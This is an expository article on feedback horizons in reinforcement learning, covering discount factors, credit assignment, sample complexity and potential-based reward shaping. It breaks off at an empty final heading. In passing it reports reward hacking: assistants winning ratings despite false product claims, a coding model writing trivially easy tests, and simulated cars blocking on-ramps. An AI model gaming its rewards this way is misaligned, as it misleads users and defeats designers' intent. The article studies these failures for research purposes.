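# Feedback time horizon: how early evaluation helps learning and when it departs from what designers intend

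## What a feedback horizon is

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it to raise its scores. The feedback horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences count toward its score. It can be a fraction of a second or several months. Whoever sets up the training chooses it, sometimes without noticing, and the choice affects both how fast the program learns and what it learns to do.

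Suppose a customer tells a shopping chatbot that they want a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot discusses three models, and the customer buys one. The company that trains the chatbot can ask for a rating when the chat ends or a month later, when the customer has been watching the television. The early rating is cheap and arrives at once, but a false claim about the resolution can earn as good a rating as a true one because the customer has not yet opened the box. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants on end-of-chat ratings from simulated customers, and satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell. The later rating would expose the false claim, but the company would have to wait a month for it, and by then a late delivery or a price cut at another shop may also have affected the rating.

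### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. An agent (here the chatbot) interacts with an environment, which is everything it acts on. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, such as the conversation so far and the product list. An action is one choice, such as the next message. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as "recommend the cheapest model that meets the request." After an action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In a board game, the reward might be 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other move.

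The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Designers often give later rewards less weight. They pick a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward's weight by it for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86, and one 17 steps away counts as 0.84, so the agent gains a little by reaching the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the agent myopic. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) uses a common rule of thumb that puts the planning horizon at 1/(1−γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

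Discount factors are easy to misjudge when steps are very short. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a self-driving car that acts ten times a second. At γ = 0.9, a reward falls to a tenth of its weight in about 2 seconds. At 0.99 that takes 23 seconds, and at 0.999 nearly 4 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the car gives almost no weight to a collision one minute ahead, even though 0.99 looks close to 1.

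The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. Murphy's example is a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. If the agent always heads for the bottom exit and γ = 0.9, the bottom square has a value of 1, the middle 0.9 and the top 0.81. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the advantage of an action as how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. Stepping up from the middle square and then heading down yields 0.73, while heading straight down yields 0.9, so stepping up has an advantage of −0.17. When γ is 0 or 1, the advantage no longer distinguishes between moving up and moving down from the middle square. At γ = 0, the top and middle squares have a value of 0 whichever way the agent moves. At γ =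 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so both moves yield 1.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions produced a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a task in which an agent must pick up a key early on to open a door much later. The agent receives the reward when it opens the door, and nothing in the reward distinguishes picking up the key from the steps in between.

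Unlike these terms, the intended return refers to what the designer wants. It is the value of a whole course of behavior by the designer's own standard, whether or not anyone can compute it. Training uses a proxy reward, which may rank behavior differently. Knox imagines a car that earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes scores +3, while a car that stays parked scores 0. Any sensible passenger would rather stay parked, but seven of the nine published driving rewards that Knox's team could check in this way ranked a drive that crashes above staying parked.

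Reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward through behavior the designer would reject. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the proxy is average speed. The automated cars learn to block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps do not move. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return, and proves that, when all stochastic policies are considered, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether the policy that training produces is good or bad.

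### Evaluation window and optimization horizon

The feedback horizon has two parts. The evaluation window is the stretch of behavior and consequences an evaluator has seen when giving a score. The optimization horizon is the number of later rewards that training credits to an action. Either can be short while the other is long.

A coding task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short window with a long optimization horizon. A language model first writes test cases for a programming problem and receives a score for whether the tests are correct. It then writes a program and receives a score for passing those tests. Each score comes as soon as its step is over, before anyone finds out whether the program is useful. But ordinary training maximizes the sum of the two scores, so the first step also gets credit for the second step's score. Writing tests that are correct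 but trivially easy therefore earns the first score and makes the second easier to get.

The shopping assistant with the late rating is the opposite case. The evaluator has seen the chat, the purchase and the product in use, so the window is long. But training applies the rating to that one conversation and gives it no credit for anything that comes later, so the optimization horizon is as short as possible, equivalent to γ = 0.

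Older work uses similar terms for different concepts. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish an "evaluation horizon" from a "planning horizon", which is an optimization horizon. Their evaluation horizon is the discount factor they use to judge the finished policy. It belongs to the intended return and is unrelated to what an evaluator had seen. Knox makes the same distinction between a problem's own discount factor and the algorithm's, which practitioners usually set lower to keep learning stable.

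The feedback horizon is also distinct from how often rewards arrive. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. Rewards are sparse when, except in a few rare instances, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. They are delayed when the effect of an action shows up many steps later. For example, if a ship takes ten seconds to respond to its rudder and the agent steering it receives a score for its course every second, the rewards are frequent but reflect actions taken ten seconds earlier. A one-question quiz that rewards only a very unlikely answer has sparse rewards but no delay. Replacing one final score with many step scores therefore does not by itself shorten the feedback horizon. The effect depends on whether the evaluator scores each step before its consequences are known, and on whether training still credits early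 steps with later scores.

### Learnability and fidelity

A feedback scheme can be judged by its learnability and its fidelity. Learnability is how little experience an agent needs to find a policy that does well under the feedback. Fidelity is how well the best policy under that feedback meets the designer's standard. End-of-chat ratings may be easy to learn from but have low fidelity. A reward given only for a finished mathematical proof may have high fidelity but be nearly impossible to learn from, since an untrained agent never finishes one.

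Not every flaw in a reward is a loss of fidelity; some reduce learnability without causing reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards, describes a case in which a bad answer gets a proxy reward above the average of what the model currently produces but below that of the best answer. The best answer still has the highest proxy reward, so a perfect learner would end up choosing it. But the paper proves that training can stall near the bad answer, which slows the rise in true reward.

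### Splitting the shortfall

Write Jmax for the highest intended return that any available policy achieves. Let h be the horizon used in training, Jₕ the intended return of the policy that is best according to the feedback at that horizon, and Lₕ the intended return of the policy that training actually finds. Then

Jmax − Lₕ = (Jmax − Jₕ) + (Jₕ − Lₕ)

The left side is the total shortfall. The first term on the right is the shortfall of the best policy at horizon h, which reflects fidelity. The second is the further loss from imperfect learning, which reflects learnability given the agent's experience so far. The equation always holds because Jₕ is subtracted and added back. (If several policies tie for best at horizon h, any fixed choice among them will do.) Lefebvre and Durand published a similar result in which the horizon is a discount factor, the reward is correct, and the two terms are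 called bias and variance. Their result is an inequality because they measure the largest loss over all states, but the equation is exact for each state.

In a small example from Knox, an agent can take either of two loops from a starting point, each two steps long. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. With discount factor γ, the return from one trip is 1 on the left loop and 2γ on the right, so the best policy switches from left to right as γ rises above 0.5.

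Suppose the designer wants the largest total over 100 steps, or 50 trips. Suppose also that an agent with a long horizon has had too little experience and takes the right loop on only 30 trips, while an agent with a short horizon learns its simpler lesson perfectly and always goes left. In a variation, the reward of 2 comes from a faulty sensor, so the designer counts the right loop as worthless.

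| Horizon and reward | Jmax | Jₕ | Lₕ | First term | Second term | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct reward | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Short, correct reward | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Long, faulty sensor | 50 | 0 | 20 | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| Short, faulty sensor | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a correct reward, shortening the horizon usually reduces the learning loss, because there is less to get wrong, but it increases the loss of fidelity. Jiang and colleagues formalize the first effect for a problem with known rewards. When the discount factor γ is 0, only one policy can be optimal, barring ties, however the environment responds to actions. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of potentially optimal policies, and as γ nears 1 the set grows to include almost every policy. Chance patterns in a small amount of data can mislead an agent choosing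 from that larger set. In their tests on small random problems, the γ that gave the best results was on average well below 0.99, even though they judged the results at γ = 0.99.

The first term may not grow at all. Lefebvre and Durand note that if there are finitely many states and actions, there is always some discount factor beyond which the best policy stops changing, so shortening the horizon to that point does not change the best policy. Where actions don't influence later states, γ = 0 is as good as any other value. A recommender system comes close to this if one recommendation doesn't affect the outcome of the next.

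In the last two rows of the table, shortening the horizon makes the first term smaller. The long-run proxy reward is itself wrong in these cases, so a longer horizon gives the agent more of the wrong thing to pursue. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, easy tests no longer earn reward twice once training stops crediting them with the second score. The second term in the third row is negative because the half-trained agent has not yet learned to exploit the sensor properly, so it does better by the designer's standard than a fully trained one would.

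More experience therefore drives the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged. With a correct reward, this favors lengthening the horizon as data accumulates, as Jiang and colleagues observed. With the faulty sensor, more data at the long horizon would raise the shortfall from 30 to 50.

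## Why delayed feedback is harder to learn from

Delay makes learning harder in several ways that call for different remedies. An agent may never come across a late reward. If it does, the reward is often noisy and doesn't show which of the many earlier actions led to it.

### Finding the reward

Suppose an agent has to make 10 binary choices and receives a reward only if all 10 are right. If it guesses at random, it succeeds about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries. With 20 choices, it succeeds about once in a million. Every failed try gets a reward of zero, so the agent can't tell a try with 19 right choices from one with none.

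A milestone reward after every five right choices makes the task far easier. The agent needs about 32 tries to find the first five. If it then repeats those while searching for the next five, it needs about 32 more, so all 20 choices take about 128 tries. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a scale of such feedback, with a label after every k steps. A small k is close to step-by-step feedback, while a k equal to the length of the task leaves only feedback on the outcome. Milestones help only if the designer knows which intermediate results lie on the way to the goal. Shaping rewards, another remedy, raise the same concern.

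Even for language models, which don't start from random guesses, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes 20 steps correctly in 12% of attempts but 100 steps in only one attempt in 38,000. At 99% per step, it completes the 100 steps 37% of the time. A fairly small gain on single steps can therefore make a distant reward attainable, which is one reason to train on short tasks first. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies when practice at reaching nearby goals also makes an agent better at reaching distant ones.

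### Noise and misplaced credit

Once rewards arrive, the agent has to estimate which actions raise the return, and longer episodes usually make the return noisier. Suppose each step adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Over T steps the variances add up to T, so the return has a standard deviation of √T, or about 3 for 10 steps and 32 for 1,000. Suppose also that a good first action adds 1 to the return. Averaging over n episodes divides the noise by √n, so the agent needs 40 episodes of 10 steps or 4,000 episodes of 1,000 steps to reduce the noise to 0.5, half the size of the effect. If the random amounts tend to rise and fall together, the variance grows faster, up to T².

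The variance of a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of an episode never exceeds 1/4, however long the episode, but that reward is the only feedback on every action in it. GRPO, a common method for training language models on outcome rewards, makes several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own. It applies the result equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt. If one attempt in four succeeds, each of its tokens gets +0.75, and each token in the three failures gets −0.25. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, observes that a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

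Training's effects on irrelevant actions eventually average out, because these actions are about as common in failures as in successes, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts succeed, and a harmless action, such as printing a blank line, appears in a random 8 of the 16. The action splits evenly between successes and failures only 38% of the time. The other 62% of the time, training makes it more or less likely even though it didn't affect the outcome. If the attempts contain 100 such actions, an average update pushes about 62 of them in an arbitrary direction.

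Zhang's survey notes that the variance depends not only on length but also on how the actions correlate and on the mix of attempts, so no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. This qualifies an estimate given earlier in the survey, that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one.

### Discounting as a shorter horizon

Discounting reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards. The weights 1, γ, γ², and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the rule of thumb for the planning horizon. More than a third of the total weight lies beyond that horizon for both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so it is not a sharp cutoff. With the independent noise from the example above, the variance of the discounted return levels off at 1/(1−γ²) as episodes get longer, which is about 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99.

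The price is that the agent may come to prefer a different action. Let it choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after k steps. The later reward is worth 10γᵏ, so waiting is better only if

k < ln 10 / ln(1/γ)

When an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 later, its discount factor γ limits how long it will wait. The limit is about 22 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 229 for γ = 0.99. If the larger reward is 100 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at 3.7 and waits, while an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at less than 0.001 and takes the smaller reward. More data will not change the second agent's choice, because the choice is correct under its discount factor. If the designer cares about the undiscounted total, each such choice loses 9.

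Planners that discount future rewards often gather too little information, because the drawbacks of gathering it are immediate and the benefits come later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with one that also values information for its own sake. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs). Both made about six observations on the first task and two on the second, because any benefit from further observations was too far in the future. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often than the ordinary one, by 7 percentage points on the first task and 22 on the second. On another task, with only one observation action available, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor.

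Developers of language models rarely use this remedy. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, a lower γ would mostly penalize length. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.999, the discounted reward at the first token would be 0.61 for a 500-token answer and 0.05 for a 3,000-token answer.

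### When a shorter horizon gives better policies

Despite the reversal, a short horizon can produce a better policy even by the designer's long-run standard. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that shows how. In their setting, an agent tries each action in each state n times, estimates from this how the environment responds, and then plans as if the estimate were exact. The designer judges the resulting policy with discount factor γ_eval, while the agent plans with a γ that is no larger. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's policy. With probability at least 1−δ,

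loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2·S·A·|Π| / δ) / (2n)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ for some environment with these rewards.

The first term is the loss from planning with γ instead of γ_eval. It doesn't depend on the data, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model. It halves when n quadruples, but it rises steeply with γ. It contains the factor 1/(1−γ) twice, once because values can be that large and once because an error about the next state recurs at every later step. |Π| also grows with γ, as noted earlier. The γ that minimizes the bound is therefore low when data is scarce and higher when data is plentiful.

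The bound gives the right direction but is far too loose for choosing a value of γ. If γ_eval is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, no policy can lose more than 100. Yet for a problem with ten states and two actions, at 95% confidence, the bound's second term at γ = 0.99 stays above 100 until the agent has tried every action in every state more than 100,000 times. The experiments of Jiang and colleagues are better evidence, and they used an average of between 2.5 and 25 samples per state and action. Across 1,000 random problems of that size, the loss was typically U-shaped in γ, and in almost every problem the best γ tended to rise with the amount of data. A similar pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated trajectories before each move. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number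 of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

A designer can choose γ by holding back part of the data and testing candidate policies on it. Jiang and colleagues found that this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size. Lefebvre and Durand later found that shorter horizons may help most when the agent sees only part of the state.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more exact account of what a lower discount factor does. Regularization is the general name for restraints that keep a model from fitting chance patterns. They studied temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of a state toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They proved that running it with a lower γ produces the same sequence of estimates as running it with γ_eval and adding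 a penalty of λV², where V is the estimated value of the current state and

λ = (γ_eval − γ) / 2γ

The rewards and the learning rate also have to be rescaled. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. The penalty pulls large estimates toward zero, including those that are large only by chance.

This explains when a lower discount factor helps. The penalty applies each time the agent visits a state, so it barely restrains the estimates for rarely visited states, which are often the least reliable. Accordingly, in tests on small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found larger gains when the data covered the states evenly. Gains were also larger when data was scarce and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. On simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, lower discount factors generally did better as the data shrank, though the pattern varied considerably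 between robots. An ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well in the grid worlds, and sometimes better and sometimes worse on the robots. A designer can therefore reduce overfitting without lowering the discount factor. However, because of the equivalence, a penalty on values strong enough to imitate γ = 0.9 brings the same preference for a reward of 1 now over 10 later.

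### Long horizons without much more data

All this suggests that long tasks need more data than short ones. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the horizon, even when the total reward of an episode can't exceed 1. This cap makes the comparison fair, because without it a longer episode could have a larger total reward, and errors would grow simply because the rewards did.

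Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved the conjecture. For problems with a limited number of states and actions, they found a method that requires a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The method builds a finite list of policies that is sure to contain a nearly optimal one, and reuses recorded transitions to simulate policies the agent has never run. It is a theoretical result and isn't practical to use, because its running time is exponential.

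Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient method. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the agent has seldom tried, so that the agent goes and tries them. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs about

S·A/ε² + S²·A/ε

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. One-step problems already need about S·A/ε². With 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.05, that makes 12,000 episodes against 8,000, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

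In the example of 20 binary choices, the random guesser needs a million tries because it explores badly. Suppose a wrong choice leads to a dead end that the agent can recognize. An agent that remembers which choice led there, and avoids it next time, rules out one wrong choice with each failure, so it needs at most 21 tries. The reward still comes only at the end, so the delay is the same for both agents. The difficulty in problems of this kind is exploration, meaning how the agent decides what to try next and what it can observe along the way.

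The theorems have limits that matter for delayed feedback. They count episodes, not elapsed time, so an agent whose episodes take a month still waits a month for each one. They also assume that the environment responds in the same way throughout an episode; if the response can change between steps, the horizon matters again. Most importantly, the bounds grow with the number of states. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and the number of possible texts is enormous.

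### The effective horizon

Most practical algorithms explore largely at random, yet they solve many long tasks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to explain why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They worked out the complete structure of 155 deterministic tasks, drawn from Atari games and other benchmarks, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would lead to the highest average reward if all later actions were random.

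The effective horizon generalizes this rule. Imagine an agent that tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one m times with random actions, and takes the first step of the sequence with the best average return. If A is the number of actions, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m

for the cheapest k and m that give at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The agent then needs about T²·A^H steps of experience for a task of length T, whereas the worst case is on the order of T·A^T. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case figure is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, and two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solved the task in under 1.5 million steps.

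The effective horizon separates how long feedback is delayed from how hard it is to learn from. Suppose the agent in the example with 20 binary choices instead receives one point for each right choice, all at the end. A right first choice now raises the average final score by 1, while random variation in the other 19 choices gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.2. About 40 tries of each option are usually enough to show which is better, and the same tries also give information about the other choices. The feedback comes as late as before, but the effective horizon is short because the final score reflects partial success. When only a perfect sequence earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the task.

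The measure also predicts how much experience training takes. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual amounts was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The measure also tracked how much faster PPO learned when it started from a pre-trained policy instead of random actions. However, the evidence covers only deterministic tasks with a fixed set of actions, and calculating the effective horizon requires a full map of the task. The measure also leaves out generalization, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar ones.

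### Language-model agents

The same distinction helps explain results with language models. DeepSeek-R1, which learned mathematical reasoning from rewards for correct final answers, writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 competition. Zhang suggests that one reward can be enough for so many tokens because only a few of the decisions in them are critical. Learning this way is harder for an agent that uses tools. In one setup for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and the result of each turn depended on files and programs that the agent could only partly see.

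Zhang's survey describes two cases in which outcome rewards failed at such lengths. In RAGEN, a 2025 project, agents fell into an "echo trap", repeating safe behavior instead of making progress. In ArCHer, an earlier project, standard PPO with one reward per episode didn't learn an effective policy over many turns, while a version that also assigned credit to individual turns did. Video-editing agents, discussed later, also learned little from outcome rewards on their longest tasks. These cases show that outcome rewards can fail on long tasks, but not how fast the problem worsens with length.

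*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives figures for a related problem, training a verifier to judge whether a chain of reasoning is correct. For chains of 20 steps, the verifier needed about 6.7 times fewer examples with feedback on every step than with feedback on the outcome alone. The paper puts the ratio at 21.7 for 100 steps. Both figures match n/ln n for a chain of n steps, so the advantage grows a little more slowly than the chain does.

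*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that for learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, outcome feedback is statistically equivalent to step-by-step feedback, up to factors polynomial in the horizon. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a ratio of 21.7 at 100 steps is well within a polynomial factor, though the extra examples could still be expensive for a developer. The theorem also requires that the recorded attempts cover the states and actions that good policies would use. An agent that has never found a good solution has no such record, so it still has to solve the exploration problem first.

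## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

When a task's own reward comes too late or too rarely to learn from, a designer can add a shaping reward that arrives sooner. The agent may then learn to collect the extra reward and neglect the task, as one agent did when it learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of shaping reward that doesn't change which policies are best.

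### The theorem

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. A move to a much more promising state earns a bonus, and a move back costs about as much. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa, however the environment works and however poor the potential is.

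To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero when γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the first term is zero when the final state has a potential of zero. (With γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.) Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

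The same sum can start from any later state, so shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(s) and the expected return of each action in that state by the same amount. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two, so it doesn't change, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) point out. The notes also trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975. Klassen's talk *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) adds that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it.

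The shaping terms cancel within each episode, so it doesn't matter how much of the state the agent can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only a few squares around them.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use potentials, but one who knows the task may have other options. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions worth 10 and 1. A bonus of 2 for the worse action doesn't change the best choice, but it would if the actions were worth 2 and 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to the reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

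### A corridor with a perfect potential

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 3. It can step forward or back, except at square 0, where it can only step forward. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching square 3, where the episode ends, and γ is 0.9. Under the best policy, the values of squares 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The designer uses these values as potentials and sets the potential of square 3 to zero.

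| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |

Every correct step now scores 0 and every backward step scores less. An agent that considers only the next reward acts optimally, because the potential adds information about the distant reward to each step. The original reward gave no such information until the last step.

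The same thing happens in any task if the potential equals the optimal value of each state. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer estimates them. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent crosses a grid, receives a reward of -1 per step and moves in the intended direction only 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

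### Cutting the horizon short

The theorem assumes that the agent counts shaping rewards all the way to the end. Suppose instead that it looks h steps ahead before each move and ignores everything later. The sum now stops at step h, and the agent maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r₍ₕ₋₁₎ + γʰΦ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is still the same for every plan, but sₕ depends on what the agent does in those h steps, so the potential at sₕ affects which plan looks best. It replaces all the rewards after the cutoff. The agent loses nothing by stopping early if this potential equals the optimal value. Any error in it is weighted by γʰ, which for γ = 0.9 is 0.9 when h is 1, 0.35 when h is 10 and 0.005 when h is 50.

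Suppose the designer underrates square 2 of the corridor and gives it a potential of 0.7 instead of 1. From square 1, an agent that looks one step ahead compares 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for moving forward with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for moving back. It moves back, then forward again to square 1, and repeats this without ever reaching the goal. With the same potential, an agent that looks two steps ahead from square 1 moves forward, because its calculation includes the reward of 1 itself, worth 0.9 after discounting.

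How shaping affects the two parts of the shortfall described earlier depends on the horizon. With the full horizon, shaping does not change the best policy, so it can affect only how well the agent learns, not fidelity. With a short horizon, fidelity depends on the potential. A good potential lets the designer shorten the horizon with little loss of fidelity, whereas with no potential, the one-step agent in square 1 would get the same reward for moving forward or back. If a person's judgment replaces Φ at h = 1, the setup resembles the approval rewards covered in a later section.

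*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Westenbroek and colleagues lowered the discount factor to zero. They computed a value function in simulation for balancing a pole on a cart, then used it to shape the reward. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor again.

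### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this tradeoff into a training method. They call the potential a heuristic, meaning a prior guess at the optimal value of each state. A designer can write it by hand or fit it to recorded data. The method replaces the reward and the discount factor with

r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) and λγ

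where λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent maximizes the next reward plus the discounted potential of the next state, as in the one-step case above. In between, λ sets how much the agent learns about the future from its own experience and how much it takes from the potential. The method starts with a low λ and raises it as the agent gathers data, so an imperfect potential loses its influence over time.

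Ordinary potential-based shaping gives the same objective if the agent discounts with λγ instead of γ. The potentials then no longer cancel, and apart from the starting potential, they leave the (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) term in the formula. Cheng and colleagues warn that maximizing this short-horizon return from the starting state alone isn't enough, because at λ = 0 the agent would learn only its first move. Their agent therefore plays full-length episodes and learns to act well in every state it reaches, using the lower discount factor only in the learning step.

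They proved that the agent's total loss in the original task is the sum of a regret and a bias. The regret is zero if the agent finds the best policy for the modified task. The bias is the loss from solving the modified task instead of the original one, and it is zero at every λ if the potential equals the optimal value. Adding the same constant to all potentials makes no difference. If the potential is off by at most ε after the best such adjustment, the bias is at most

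ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9, the bound is about 30ε at λ = 0.5 and 100ε at λ = 0. These are worst cases, and the loss can be much smaller. In the corridor with the underrated square, the agent walks to the goal for any λ above about 0.32. At that threshold, the planning horizon is about 1.4 steps, compared with 10 in the original task.

How a potential ranks the states matters more than its exact numbers. Cheng and colleagues show this with a chain of ten states, where a small reward lies close by on the left and the best policy goes right, through a penalty. An agent with its discount factor halved acted myopically, and using that myopic policy's values as the potential didn't help at λ = 0.5. The values of a random policy did help, even though that policy earned less from the starting state than the myopic one, because its values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as the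 optimal values.

The team tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received −1 per step until it did. The potential was based on the distance to the target. A standard algorithm struggled with both the plain reward and ordinary potential-based shaping, but the heuristic-guided version learned the task much faster. On four other robots, the potential came from recorded attempts by partly trained policies. Learning again sped up, though only slightly for one robot, and for another the final policy may have been worse.

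Two comparisons suggest that the gain came from combining a shorter horizon with a useful potential. Lowering the discount factor without a potential brought no improvement over the same algorithm at its usual discount factor. On a hopping robot, a λ of about 0.95 worked best, and performance dropped once λ went above 0.98. If γ is 0.99, a λ of 0.95 cuts the planning horizon from 100 steps to about 17. Ordinary shaping did worse than no shaping in these tests. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons: it changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm was sensitive, and it gave the algorithm no signal to shorten its horizon, even though the potential made that possible.

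### Potentials as starting estimates

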